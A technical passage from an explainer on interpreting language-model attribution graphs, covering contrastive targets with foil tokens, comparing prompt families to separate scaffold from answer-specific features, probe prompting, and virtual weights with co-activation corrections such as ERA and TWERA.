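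Centring does little about a feature that raises only numbers. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are numbers, and N adds 3 to each number. Its average effect on all tokens is 0.03, so its centred edge to 95 is 2.97, almost the same as before. (In the invented model with four tokens, centring would reduce N's edge to 0.75 and put it below S and M, but only because three quarters of that vocabulary are numbers.)

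For the same reason, centring would not have removed the features that Hanna and Ameisen suspect of raising both "a" and "an". Removing them would require using the "an" logit minus the "a" logit as the target. The mean vector cancels in that subtraction, so the difference is the same whether or not the logits are centred.

### Following the contrast back through the graph

Direct contributions cover only the last step. To find the total contribution of an earlier feature, one works backward from the output and passes each later feature's contribution to its inputs. If $T_u$ is the total contribution of a later feature $u$, then

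$$T_s = C_s(t, f) + \sum_u \frac{A_{s \to u}}{a_u}\, T_u$$

where the fraction is the share of $u$'s activation that comes from $s$. As Ameisen and colleagues define the edges, these shares add up to 1 for an active feature if there are no biases. The shares can be negative, and the formula assumes that active features stay active.

Suppose again that the "_6 + _9" feature supplies half of S's input. With 92 as the foil, S contributes 2, so "_6 + _9" gets an attribution of 1 through S. With 85 as the foil, S contributes 0 and passes no attribution back. If "_6 + _9" directly raises all numbers ending in 5 equally, its direct effect also cancels, so the whole path for the last digit disappears. The path for the size of the sum remains because it feeds M.

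A contrast can also highlight features that a reader might dismiss because of their labels. For example, on "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for the type of expression should contribute positively when 9 is the foil.

The direct contribution alone can miss important features. In Hanna and Ameisen's study, features for the planned word "accountant" made "an" more likely. To test whether these features wrote directly to the logit of "an", the researchers changed them while freezing all the others, which blocked effects through later features. Turning the planning features off did less damage than it had without freezing, and strengthening them hurt as often as it helped. Much of the support for "an" therefore passes through later features that promote articles, and only a contrast traced back through those features would measure the planning features' full contribution.

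But some background activity remains after this backward pass. If a feature for "this is an addition problem" supplies a quarter of M's input, it gets a contribution of 0.5 through M with 85 as the foil, even though it fires on every addition problem. This is reasonable, since M might not have fired without it. The contrast removes features that affect both answers equally, but not those that are active on every sum and help an answer-specific feature fire. Finding those requires comparing prompts.

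### Tools for other targets

Circuit-tracer can target other functions of the logits instead of the most likely next tokens, and Hanna and colleagues give the difference between two or more tokens as an example. Their package page for version 0.5.0 lists a demonstration of custom targets, which can be "specific logits or directions". A direction can be any weighted combination of output vectors, so it could represent the logit for "95" minus the average logit of the foils.

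The target can also be a concept instead of a token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses circuit-tracer in a framework for this kind of attribution. A linear probe is a direction in a model's activity that researchers fit to detect a concept, such as whether a sentence is true. A concept target suits questions about what the model represents, but a large contribution to a concept is not evidence that the concept decided the answer.

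Building a graph of transcoder features is difficult for very long prompts. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead traced logit differences through the model's whole hidden states, the vectors at each layer and position. Their method doesn't need transcoders, and they applied it to prompts averaging more than 12,000 tokens. However, a hidden state mixes many features, so their graphs show which positions and layers matter but not which concepts.

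### When there is no obvious foil

Alternative answers are easy to list in arithmetic but not in most text. Tan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how often a clear foil exists. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen-3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, long tasks with tools, mathematics and coding. For each failure, four language models proposed the first token at which the model went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The foil had to be a token that would put the answer back on a correct course, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the foil's by more than 1.

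Tan and colleagues found a suitable pair in 17% of the failures on tool tasks, about 20% of those in coding and instruction following, and 41% of those in mathematics. Their strict rule excludes cases where a better token existed but the models they tried could not continue correctly from it, so a looser rule would yield more pairs. Even so, many mistakes do not seem to result from a choice between two tokens.

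Where a pair did exist, the results were mixed. In one case, the user asked for a text without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where " and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in that model, but it clearly did in a larger one. Tan and colleagues judged that, on three of the benchmarks, scores for the prompt's words were enough to explain most of the cases they analysed. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even with a graph. After "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4", for example, the model predicted "0" instead of the correct "1". Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining such errors requires analysing units smaller than hidden states. This seems likely, given how much of addition depends on individual features, but they did not test it.

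The digit example also shows why answers of several tokens are hard to compare. Haiku has a single token for 95, but suppose a model writes one digit at a time. The difference between 95 and 85 is then a choice between "9" and "8", which does not determine the last digit, since "9" could also begin 92. Comparing 95 with 92 requires a second graph, for the prompt with "9" already written, because both answers begin with the same token. Once two answers diverge, their later tokens follow different texts, so a single graph cannot compare them.

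The Inseq library, which scores how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output, can help when the two answers line up word by word. For example, Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* compares two Italian translations of "I said hi to the manager" that differ only in whether the article before "manager" is masculine ("il") or feminine ("la"). Two free-form answers to a question would rarely line up this way. Tan and colleagues propose extending the method to contrasts between phrases or whole steps of reasoning.

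With open-ended questions, a poor foil can also hide the most interesting part of the answer. Haiku suggested visual disturbances as a symptom to check for in the pregnant patient because it had apparently identified pre-eclampsia. If the foil were another symptom of pre-eclampsia, the features for that diagnosis would probably cancel, and the contrast would mostly show why the model chose one symptom over the other. A doctor would probably care more about the diagnosis, so a symptom of gallbladder disease would be a better foil.

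The same applies when explaining the type of answer. Yin and Neubig found that words related to counting or measurement, such as "age", help GPT-2 choose a number over words that aren't numbers. A contrast between two numbers could easily cancel that evidence. Explaining why a model gave a number at all requires either a foil such as "the" or the first term of the sum, $\ln P(\text{number})$. Both give N the largest contribution of the three features. Similarly, if Haiku names a person when it should have said it didn't know, a contrast between two names could cancel the features that made it answer, so the foil should be the first word of a refusal.

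## Comparing prompts to find what changes with the answer

When researchers contrast two answers, they still give credit to features such as "this is an addition problem", which are active on every sum but help an answer-specific feature fire. They can find these features by comparing the graphs of several prompts with the same format but different content.

Ameisen and colleagues left "math problem" features out of their diagrams by hand. They suggest comparing prompts as a possible replacement for this manual step, but only as an idea for future research. Their results are a reason for caution, because the features that fill a given role often differ from one prompt to the next.

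### Prompt families

The first step is to choose a family of prompts, such as sums in the form "calc: a+b=", and build a graph for each. The next is to mark the features that are active in every graph. If $a_s(p)$ is the activation of feature $s$ on prompt $p$, the shared features of a family $F$ are

$$\text{Shared}(F) = \{\, s : a_s(p) > 0 \ \text{for every } p \in F \,\}$$

The features outside this set may decide the answer. The table shows the result for a family of three sums, using N, S and M from the invented example and a feature for addition problems.

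| Feature | 36+59=95 | 36+49=85 | 33+59=92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this is an addition problem" | active | active | active |
| N, "say a number" | active | active | active |
| S, "the sum ends in 5" | active | active | inactive |
| M, "the sum is near 92" | active | inactive | active |

Only the first two features are active on all three prompts, which leaves S and M. S would also look like background if we compared only the first two prompts, and M would if we compared only the first and third. The result therefore depends on the choice of prompts as well as the choice of foil.

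Adding a prompt can only shrink the set of features active on every prompt, so a large and varied family of prompts reduces the risk of discarding an answer-specific feature but increases the risk of missing background features. A feature with an independent 90% chance of firing on each prompt has only a 12% chance of firing on all of 20 prompts, so a looser cutoff, such as 80% of the prompts, may work better.

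The rule also ignores how strongly a feature fires. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on one prompt and 9 on another. It counts as shared, although the difference could easily change the answer. One can avoid this by combining the comparison of prompts with a contrast between a target $t$ and a foil $f$:

$$\left(a_s(p) - \bar{a}_s\right)\left(o_{s,t} - o_{s,f}\right)$$

Here $\bar{a}_s$ is the feature's average activation over the family and $o$ its output weights. If the feature's output weight is 0.4 higher for the target than for the foil, it adds (9 − 5.5) × 0.4 = 1.4 more to the target's lead on the second prompt than it does on average. This measures only direct effects.

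### Minimal pairs and features whose absence matters

The smallest family of prompts is a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one detail. Ameisen and colleagues describe pairs in which one prompt contains a name Haiku recognizes, such as Michael Jordan, and the other contains an invented name, such as Michael Batkin.

Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default on questions like these, unless features for known people or for questions with known answers suppress them. They stay active on the Batkin prompt but are off on the Jordan prompt, so they are missing from the Jordan graph. Someone who read only that graph would see how the name leads to basketball, but not that it also switched off a refusal.

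To use invented numbers, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and the question's format adds 3 to its input. On the Batkin prompt, the input is 3, so the feature fires. On the Jordan prompt, the features for the name add −4, so the input is −1 and the feature stays off. Researchers who suspect this inactive feature matters can add it to the Jordan graph as an extra node, and its incoming edges will show that the name outweighed the format.

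The main difficulty is choosing which of tens of millions of inactive features to add. Using pairs of prompts solves this by limiting the candidates to features active on at least one of the two. The researchers also propose a search that needs no second prompt. It would ablate each active feature in turn and look for inactive features that become active as a result.

A hallucination can also depend on a feature being inactive. If a name is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, but the model has no information about the person's sport, its answer may well be a guess. To explain the guess, we have to find out why those features were off.

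Comparing the same pair of prompts misses part of the computation. The features for the question's format are active on both prompts, so they would count as background, even though they turn on the "can't answer" feature in the example.

### How probe prompts sort the features of a graph

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automated much of this work for Gemma-2 2B. They report that the graph of a short factual prompt routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features, and they cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph.

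The procedure starts from a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and keeps the features that together account for 95% of the influence. A separate language model lists the main concepts and writes four or five probe prompts about them, worded similarly to the original. For the Dallas prompt, the probes include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

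The activations on all the probes give each feature a "cross-prompt activation signature", a short list of numbers that describes where it fires. The signature includes how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, and whether these are function words like "is" or content words like "Texas". It also includes a measure of how concentrated the feature's activity is:

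$$\frac{\text{peak} - \text{mean}}{\text{peak}}$$

A feature with activations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on a five-token probe scores (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, while one with activations of 10, 8, 9, 7 and 6 scores 0.2. Fixed rules then sort the features into four roles.

| Role | Main rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one token only, in at least 80% of probes | Fires on "iPhone" |
| Say X | Peaks on function words, in layer 7 or later | Fires on "is" just before the answer |
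| Relationship | Median concentration below 0.45 | Fires across most of each probe about a state capital |
| Concept | Most of the remaining features | Fires on "Edward", "Hopper" and "painting" |

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Birardi and Paulo label one feature in layer 20 "Say (capital)" because, on one of the probes, its activation reaches 63 on the word "the" just before "capital". Without the probes, it could be mistaken for a detector of the word "is", on which it fires in the Dallas prompt with an activation of 3.6.

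On the Dallas prompt, the procedure grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A handmade version scored 0.70 and 0.30 but contained only 21 features, so the higher scores are probably due largely to the larger number of features.

### Scaffold features

Once the features have labels, researchers can compare the graphs of two prompts. Birardi and Paulo call a feature part of the "scaffold" if it appears in both graphs with the same label. Other features appear in both graphs with different labels, and the rest appear in only one. They first compared the Dallas prompt with a version about Oakland, California.

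| Group | Number of features | Share of influence, Dallas | Share of influence, Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 119 | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| In both graphs, label changes | 29 | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| In one graph only | 55 (Dallas), 62 (Oakland) | 21.7% | 19.5% |

About half of the influence on "Austin" therefore comes from features that keep the same label when the answer is "Sacramento". Dallas and Oakland are an unusually similar pair, at around the 93rd percentile among the states, but the average scaffold share for prompts about states was no lower, at 53%.

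The 29 features whose labels change between the graphs may add to this. Fifteen of them are labeled "Say (Austin)" in one graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. A feature's decoder vector is the same on every prompt, so none of the 15 can directly promote Austin on one prompt and Sacramento on the other. Their labels come from the words that follow their peaks in the probes, and they may promote the names of cities or capitals in general. If all 29 are this generic, features that hardly affect which city the model names account for up to 63% of the influence in the Dallas graph.

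The scaffold was smaller for the three other kinds of question.

| Prompts | Scaffold share of influence | In early layers | In late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 53.0% | 74.6% | 16.3% |
| Founder of a product's company | 42.2% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 35.9% | 50.9% | 9.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 25.3% | 39.7% | 4.3% |

In all four, prompts share far more features in the early layers than in the late ones, so setting the scaffold aside simplifies the early part of a graph most. The figure for books is probably too low, because about 40% of the features shared by two book graphs had unrelated labels in the two graphs. Birardi and Paulo attribute this mostly to trouble matching literary names.

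### Do the labelled features carry the answer?

Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by trying to make the model respond to one prompt with the answer to another. For example, they suppressed the features labelled with one state, strengthened those labelled with a second, and checked whether the model then named the second state's capital.

One control used random sets of features from outside the relevant supernodes, with the same number in each layer as the labelled set. A second control used the most influential features, up to the same total influence as the labelled set. The table shows how often each kind of set produced the intended answer.

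| Prompts | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

This is strong evidence that the labels pick out features that carry the answer's identity, at least for states and books. For paintings, the difference from the most influential features was not statistically significant. The low scores for influential features also fit the earlier finding that influence does not separate generic features from answer-specific ones.

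The comparison with random features was a little uneven, because the labelled result is the best of seven combinations of concepts and the random result is the best of three sets. Both results also used a search over steering strengths. With all concepts included and a single fixed strength, the labelled features succeeded on 31.4% of state pairs. The random figures are also slightly inconsistent, since single random sets reportedly succeeded on 4.6% of state pairs, and the best of three should do at least that well. Even so, 4.6% is far below the 31.4% for labelled features.

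Removing the old answer was much easier than installing a new one. Random sets of features removed it in 74% to 88% of cases, and did so more often than the labelled features for three of the four kinds of question. The disappearance of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence that the suppressed features had determined the answer.

None of this tests whether one can ignore the scaffold. One explanation Birardi and Paulo offer for the success of the labelled features is that some of them are scaffold features that have little influence but control whether the path to the answer works.

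### Subtracting paths that other text also uses

In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare prompts to isolate paths instead of features. They criticize circuit discovery, which looks for the part of a model that suffices to reproduce its output on some task, because real text draws on several skills at once. For example, if some texts in a dataset for induction (the skill of continuing "A B … A" with "B") also contain arithmetic, the circuit will include parts that do arithmetic.

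Their method has three steps, which they applied to GPT-2 small. The first is a decomposition. An MLP layer receives the sum of the residual stream $X$ and the output of the attention heads, and because the layer is nonlinear, its response to the sum differs from the sum of its responses. They add a term to make up the difference:

$$\text{MLP}(\text{attn}(X) + X) = \text{MLP}(\text{attn}(X)) + \text{MLP}(X) + \text{Cps}(X)$$

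In a toy example, the MLP turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged, the attention output is 3, and the stream is −2. The left side is then 1 and the first two terms on the right are 3 and 0, so the compensation term is −2. Doing the same for each of the 12 heads splits a layer into 29 components that add up exactly to its output. Researchers can then remove one path without affecting another path through the same MLP.

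The equation is exact because the compensation term contains whatever the other terms leave out. Chen and colleagues exclude compensation terms from their paths, so no path they find can include an effect that depends on the attention output and the stream together, like the −2 here.

The second step is ordinary pruning, which gives a circuit for each group of ten texts. In the third step, causal mediation, they compare each text with two altered versions. One is meant to keep the effects of other skills in the text, and the other to show what the model would predict from the last token alone, as "Francis" suggests "Bacon". A path counts towards the skill only if it is in the circuit of the original text and in neither of the others:

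$$\text{Eff}_{\text{skill}}(P) = \frac{\text{texts with } P \text{ in the original circuit only}}{\text{all texts}}$$

They keep paths whose score exceeds a threshold and found that 0.6 to 0.7 gave the best trade-off.

The team tested the skill of using information from the previous token, the more complex skill of induction, and four tasks in which the model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt. After they removed a skill's paths, which numbered 325 to 622, the model gave its original output at most 8% of the time, compared with 18% to 30% after they removed 500 random paths.

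The identified paths clearly matter more than random ones. But this test doesn't show that each set is specific to one skill, because removing any set ruined the model's output on all six kinds of task. For instance, without the paths for one of the example-based tasks, the model kept its original output on at most 1% of texts of any kind.

The overlaps between skills are better evidence. Induction needs information about the previous token, so the induction and previous-token skills should have much in common. In circuits found with ACDC, a standard method, only 19% of the edges for induction were also in the previous-token circuit. After the comparison with altered texts, 74% were. Completing a phrase like "from 1517 to 15" with a later year needs previous-token information but not induction. This task shared 68% of its edges with the previous-token skill and only 13% with induction. Subtracting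 the other effects therefore seems to reveal structure that they had hidden, though so far only in one small model.

Chen and colleagues state that skill paths alone can't reproduce the model's output, because a full circuit also needs the background and last-token effects.

### Features that only track the input

Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" switches off the features for the word "Dallas" and changes the answer. Comparing only these two prompts would not distinguish the "Dallas" features from features for Texas or Austin. A third prompt, in which the city changes but the answer does not, separates them. The table shows the pattern expected from idealised features.

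| Feature | Dallas → Austin | Houston → Austin | Oakland → Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | active | inactive | inactive |
| "Texas" | active | active | inactive |
| "capital" | active | active | active |

The "Dallas" feature is still a cause of the answer because it helps activate the Texas features. But the answer depends on the city only through its state, so any other city in Texas would lead to the same answer.

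In Birardi and Paulo's experiments, swapping only the features that represent the input, such as the city, produced the new answer 4.8% of the time, averaged over the four kinds of question. Swapping the features that represent the intermediate concept, such as the state, produced it 28.5% of the time, and swapping those that represent the answer itself produced it 24.7% of the time.

Including input features could even make a swap less likely to work. For books, swapping the features for the book and the author worked on 66.7% of pairs, but also swapping the features for the character reduced this to 5.6%. Someone choosing features only by what changes between prompts would have swapped all three.

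### Shared features that the answer needs

The "capital" feature is active on all three prompts in the table, so it counts as background in this comparison, but the model may need it to answer. In the invented "say Austin" example, the input from Texas alone was below the threshold, so "say Austin" would stay off without "capital".

"Capital" looks like background only because every prompt in the family asks for a capital. A second family can keep the city and change the question:

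| | Dallas | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state | Austin | Sacramento |
| Largest city in the state | Houston | Los Angeles |

Going across a row changes the Texas features, and going down a column changes the "capital" features. Features that stay active in all four cells, perhaps for statements of fact or for the word "state", are more likely to be background, though even these may be necessary for the model to answer at all.

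The features for the type of expression in "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" pose the same problem. They help the model choose 27 over 9, but they would probably be active on every prompt of the form "(a + b) * c", so we would discard them if the family contained only such prompts. Adding "assert 4 + 5 ==" to the family should prevent this.

### One role split among many features

Comparing prompts can reveal a shared role only if the same feature fills it on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A general "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but each feature they examined was active on only some of them.

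This is an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several specific features instead of one general feature. It seems to get worse with size, since larger transcoders learned less general features.

Suppose four features each promote "during" on a different three of the twelve prompts. All twelve completions then rely on a feature with the same role, but no single feature is active on all of them, so a comparison would keep all four as if each depended on the content of its prompts. "Say a number" could split the same way, with one feature for text after "=" and another for tables. Using a single format, as in the addition prompts, makes such splits less likely.

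Grouping the features before the comparison would help, because a supernode of all four "during" features is active on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues warn that grouping by hand is laborious and probably loses information. A smaller transcoder would have more general features but capture less of what the model does. They suggest the real solution is a transcoder with features at several levels of generality.

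Probe prompting automates the grouping, but it names "say" features after the words that follow them. It can therefore put the same feature in a "Say (Austin)" group on one prompt and a "Say (Sacramento)" group on another.

Splitting can also make a general feature miss some of the cases it should cover. If a transcoder learns separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its feature for U.S. cities may stop firing on those two. In a family of prompts about Dallas, Oakland and Los Angeles, the general feature would then be active on only the first two, so the rule for shared features would keep it as a candidate for deciding the answer. That would be a mistake, because the answer is Sacramento for both Oakland and Los Angeles, even though the feature is active on only one of them.

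## Separating connection from co-activation across many prompts

Comparing prompts shows which features tend to be active together, but two features can be active together without either affecting the other. For example, a feature for "this is an addition problem" and one for "say a number" are both active on every sum, yet the second may get all its input from features for the "=" sign. Researchers can check whether one feature can affect another by examining the weights between them, which are the same on every prompt. But many of these weights never have an effect, and researchers usually find the ones that do by looking at co-activation again.

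### Weights that hold for every prompt

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted a measure of this kind because results from one prompt are hard to generalise. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature can fire on other prompts without activating it.

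Where an edge in an attribution graph passes through attention heads, its strength depends on the prompt. The part that goes straight through the residual stream has a fixed strength, the virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} \Big\rangle$$

The virtual weight is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors through which the source writes before the target reads. For example, a source in layer 3 writes through three decoder vectors before a target in layer 6 reads. If their dot products with the target's encoder vector are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, the virtual weight is 0.7. On a prompt where the source has an activation of 4, it directly adds 2.8 to the target's input.

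One could also compute a weight for every attention head, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that such weights would miss connections that run through several heads in a row.

### Why a large weight can be meaningless

A CLT has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be at right angles. If 4,096 decoder vectors and 4,096 encoder vectors, all of length 1, have random directions in a space of 256 dimensions, a typical dot product between a decoder and an encoder vector has a size of about 1/√256 ≈ 0.06. But there are almost 17 million such pairs, and the largest dot product among them will be around 0.3, five times the typical size, even though the vectors are unrelated.

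Researchers call such accidental connections interference. The vectors in a trained model are not random, but training mainly penalises overlaps that cause errors, and an overlap between two features that never fire on the same text causes no errors. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network on two sets of 100 features in which features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. They describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

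*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear case from a model trained on real text. The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, which expand into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. When it completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Every time this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" correctly because the combined effect of other paths outweighs the push toward "utions".

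Olah and colleagues say their group turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference, because these graphs leave out any weight whose source is inactive. But a graph for "ACETYLCHOLINE" could still include an edge from "IN" to "utions" if "utions" were among its output tokens, because "IN" is in the prompt.

### Weighting a connection by how often it is used

Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways to correct virtual weights. Both multiply the weight by a statistic from a large sample of text. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all tokens, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

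$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\; V_{st}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the source's average direct contribution to the target, counting only tokens on which both are active.

Weak activations are often polysemantic, so the second version gives more weight to tokens on which the target fires strongly. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

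$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_t]$ also stops a target from getting low scores just because it rarely activates.

As an invented example, suppose a "say a sport" feature is active on 100 of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 2 on 50 of them and 1 on the other 50. A "tax law" feature has a virtual weight of 5 to it, but the two never fire together. A "plays" feature has a weight of only 0.2, but it has an activation of 4 on all 50 of the tokens where "say a sport" is strongest. For "tax law", both scores are 0. For "plays", they are

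$$\text{ERA} = \frac{50 \times 4}{1000} \times 0.2 = 0.04, \qquad \text{TWERA} = \frac{50 \times 2 \times 4}{50 \times 2 + 50 \times 1} \times 0.2 \approx 0.53$$

The connection with the weight of 5 drops out and the one with 0.2 stays.

Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on a feature of their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. When they ranked the connections by TWERA instead, many more of the top ones made sense. Two of the most interpretable connections from the first list, to another "say a game name" feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, stayed on the list, while many unrelated ones dropped out. This example covers only one feature, and the researchers judged by eye which connections made sense.

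To see how common unused weights are, the researchers also sampled 1,000 features from their pruned addition graphs, spread equally over the layers, and checked whether the features joined by each connection fired together in about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together in that text. Rarer text might still use some of these weights, and features from addition graphs may not be typical, so the researchers call the result suggestive of interference but not conclusive. Still, it shows that the largest weights alone are not enough to identify a circuit.

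### When co-activation gives the wrong ranking

Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores. Besides removing large unused weights, the correction changed which of the remaining connections looked important.

Two features that share a cause can be active together even if the connection between them is weak. Suppose a "sports page" feature responds to the same words that lead to "say a sport". It is active on all 100 tokens where "say a sport" is active, but its weight to "say a sport" is only 0.01. A "curling" feature has a weight of 0.75 but is active on only one of those tokens, where "say a sport" has an activation of 1. The table also includes "say a team name", which suppresses "say a sport".

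| Source | Virtual weight | Source activation on shared tokens | Shared tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tax law" | 5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "plays" | 0.2 | 4 | 50 | 0.040 | 0.53 |
| "sports page" | 0.01 | 4 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| "curling" | 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| "say a team name" | −6 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Sports page" ranks above "curling" on both scores, but it never adds more than 0.04 to the target's input, so removing it would hardly matter on any token. "Curling" adds 3 on the token it shares with the target. Without it, the target's input there would fall from 1 to −2 and the target would be off.

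The last row shows a more serious error. Suppose "say a team name" has an activation of 1 on 200 tokens where the other inputs to "say a sport" add up to 3. It lowers that total to −3, so "say a sport" stays off and the two features are never active together. Both scores are then 0, the same as for "tax law", even though the "tax law" weight has no effect and the "say a team name" weight keeps "say a sport" off on all 200 tokens. Haiku's features for well-known names suppress the "can't answer" features in this way, so a co-activation filter could remove the connection that explains why the model answers.

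Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what the target would have done without the weight. If the target's input is $h_t$, removing the source's contribution changes the target's activation by

$$\Delta a_t = a_t - \text{JumpReLU}(h_t - a_s V_{st})$$

For "say a team name", this is 0 − JumpReLU(−3 + 6) = −3 on each of the 200 tokens, or an average of −0.6 over the whole sample. The same calculation gives an average of 0.04 for "plays", so the inhibitory connection is far more important.

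In their tiny model, this measure helped explain a feature that fires on line breaks in blocks of code. Its weight from the line-break token was only weakly positive, and the more important weights were negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention gives the feature similar input on line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights mostly keep it from firing on the other whitespace.

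Turner and colleagues go on to measure what each weight does to the model's output. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, they define its effectiveness as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is 0.25 when token $j$ has a probability of 50% and about 0.001 when it has a probability of 0.1%. Promoting a token that the rest of the model makes very unlikely therefore adds very little to a weight's score. The weight from "IN" to "utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN", and "E" rises to second place.

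The typical weight from "IN" to the logits is about a third the size of the largest, but its effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. How much the model uses a weight therefore varies far more than the weight itself. This may be why TWERA depends so heavily on co-activation, since the factor that varies more in a product of two factors determines most of the ranking.

Turner and colleagues regard ERA and TWERA as approximations of effectiveness that take less computation, and found that a version of expected attribution was quite similar to effectiveness. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. But effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight helps. Only the most effective weights were consistently helpful, and those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights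 had a positive average effect on the predictions. Keeping only such weights would still leave more than 100 million to interpret in a model with a single layer. They conclude that a better set of features would help more than a better way to filter weights.

### Restricting the weights to one domain

Ameisen and colleagues also tried a simpler solution: studying only features active on one kind of prompt. For addition, they kept the features that fired on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums in an operand plot. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, which form about 4 million possible pairs, compared with tens of trillions for a CLT with 10 million features.

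Most of the remaining connections made sense when the researchers compared the operand plots of the two features. For instance, the "say a number ending in 5" feature had positive weights from both the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. A single prompt can show only one of these connections. The ones digits in 36+59 are 6 and 9, so its graph cannot show the connection from "7 + 8". The weights therefore give a more general version of the circuit in that graph.

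The restriction works because it excludes features like "tax law" before any weights are examined. It also keeps inhibitory weights, because it doesn't need a co-activation statistic for each pair. However, a feature that fires only on 36+59 and 59+36 would miss the cutoff of 10 prompts. Two features can also both pass the cutoff and never fire on the same sum, so interference within the domain is still possible. The restriction is harder to apply elsewhere, since few domains are as easy to list in full as two-digit addition.

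Restricting the domain does not filter out generic features, since they are active on every prompt in it. Adding a co-activation statistic would even favour them. Two of the ten pairs of last digits whose sum ends in 5 consist of a 6 and a 9, so "_6 + _9" is active on a fifth of the sums for which "the sum ends in 5" fires. "This is an addition problem" is active on all of them. Suppose that both features have activation $a$ whenever they fire, that the target's activation is constant, and that their weights to the target are 1 and 0.3. Their TWERA scores are then 0.2$a$ and 0.3$a$, so the background feature ranks higher, although only "_6 + _9" carries any information about the last digit.

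### Networks built from co-activation alone

Some researchers study patterns of co-activation without analyzing the weights. Deng and Jin (2026), in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, took 16,384 transcoder features from each MLP layer of two Gemma-3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They recorded which features fired together on a million tokens of educational web text and used methods from neuroscience to build a network for each layer.

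In both models, Deng and Jin found four properties that neuroscientists have described in the brain's cortex. The networks are "small-world", which usually means that neighbours are densely linked and any two features are only a few links apart. They divide into communities, and a few hub features have very many links. The fourth property is a dissociation between structure and function. In neuroscience, this means that regions with correlated activity often lack strong physical connections to each other. If it means the same for a language model, it supports treating connection and co-activation as separate questions. Deng and Jin also report that hubs and communities have recognisable meanings, ranging from how the text splits into tokens to syntax and semantics.

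A co-activation network cannot show that one feature causes another to fire. Two features in the same MLP layer cannot even affect each other during a forward pass, because all the layer's features read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. When two such features fire together, the cause must be something earlier, such as a shared input or the text itself.

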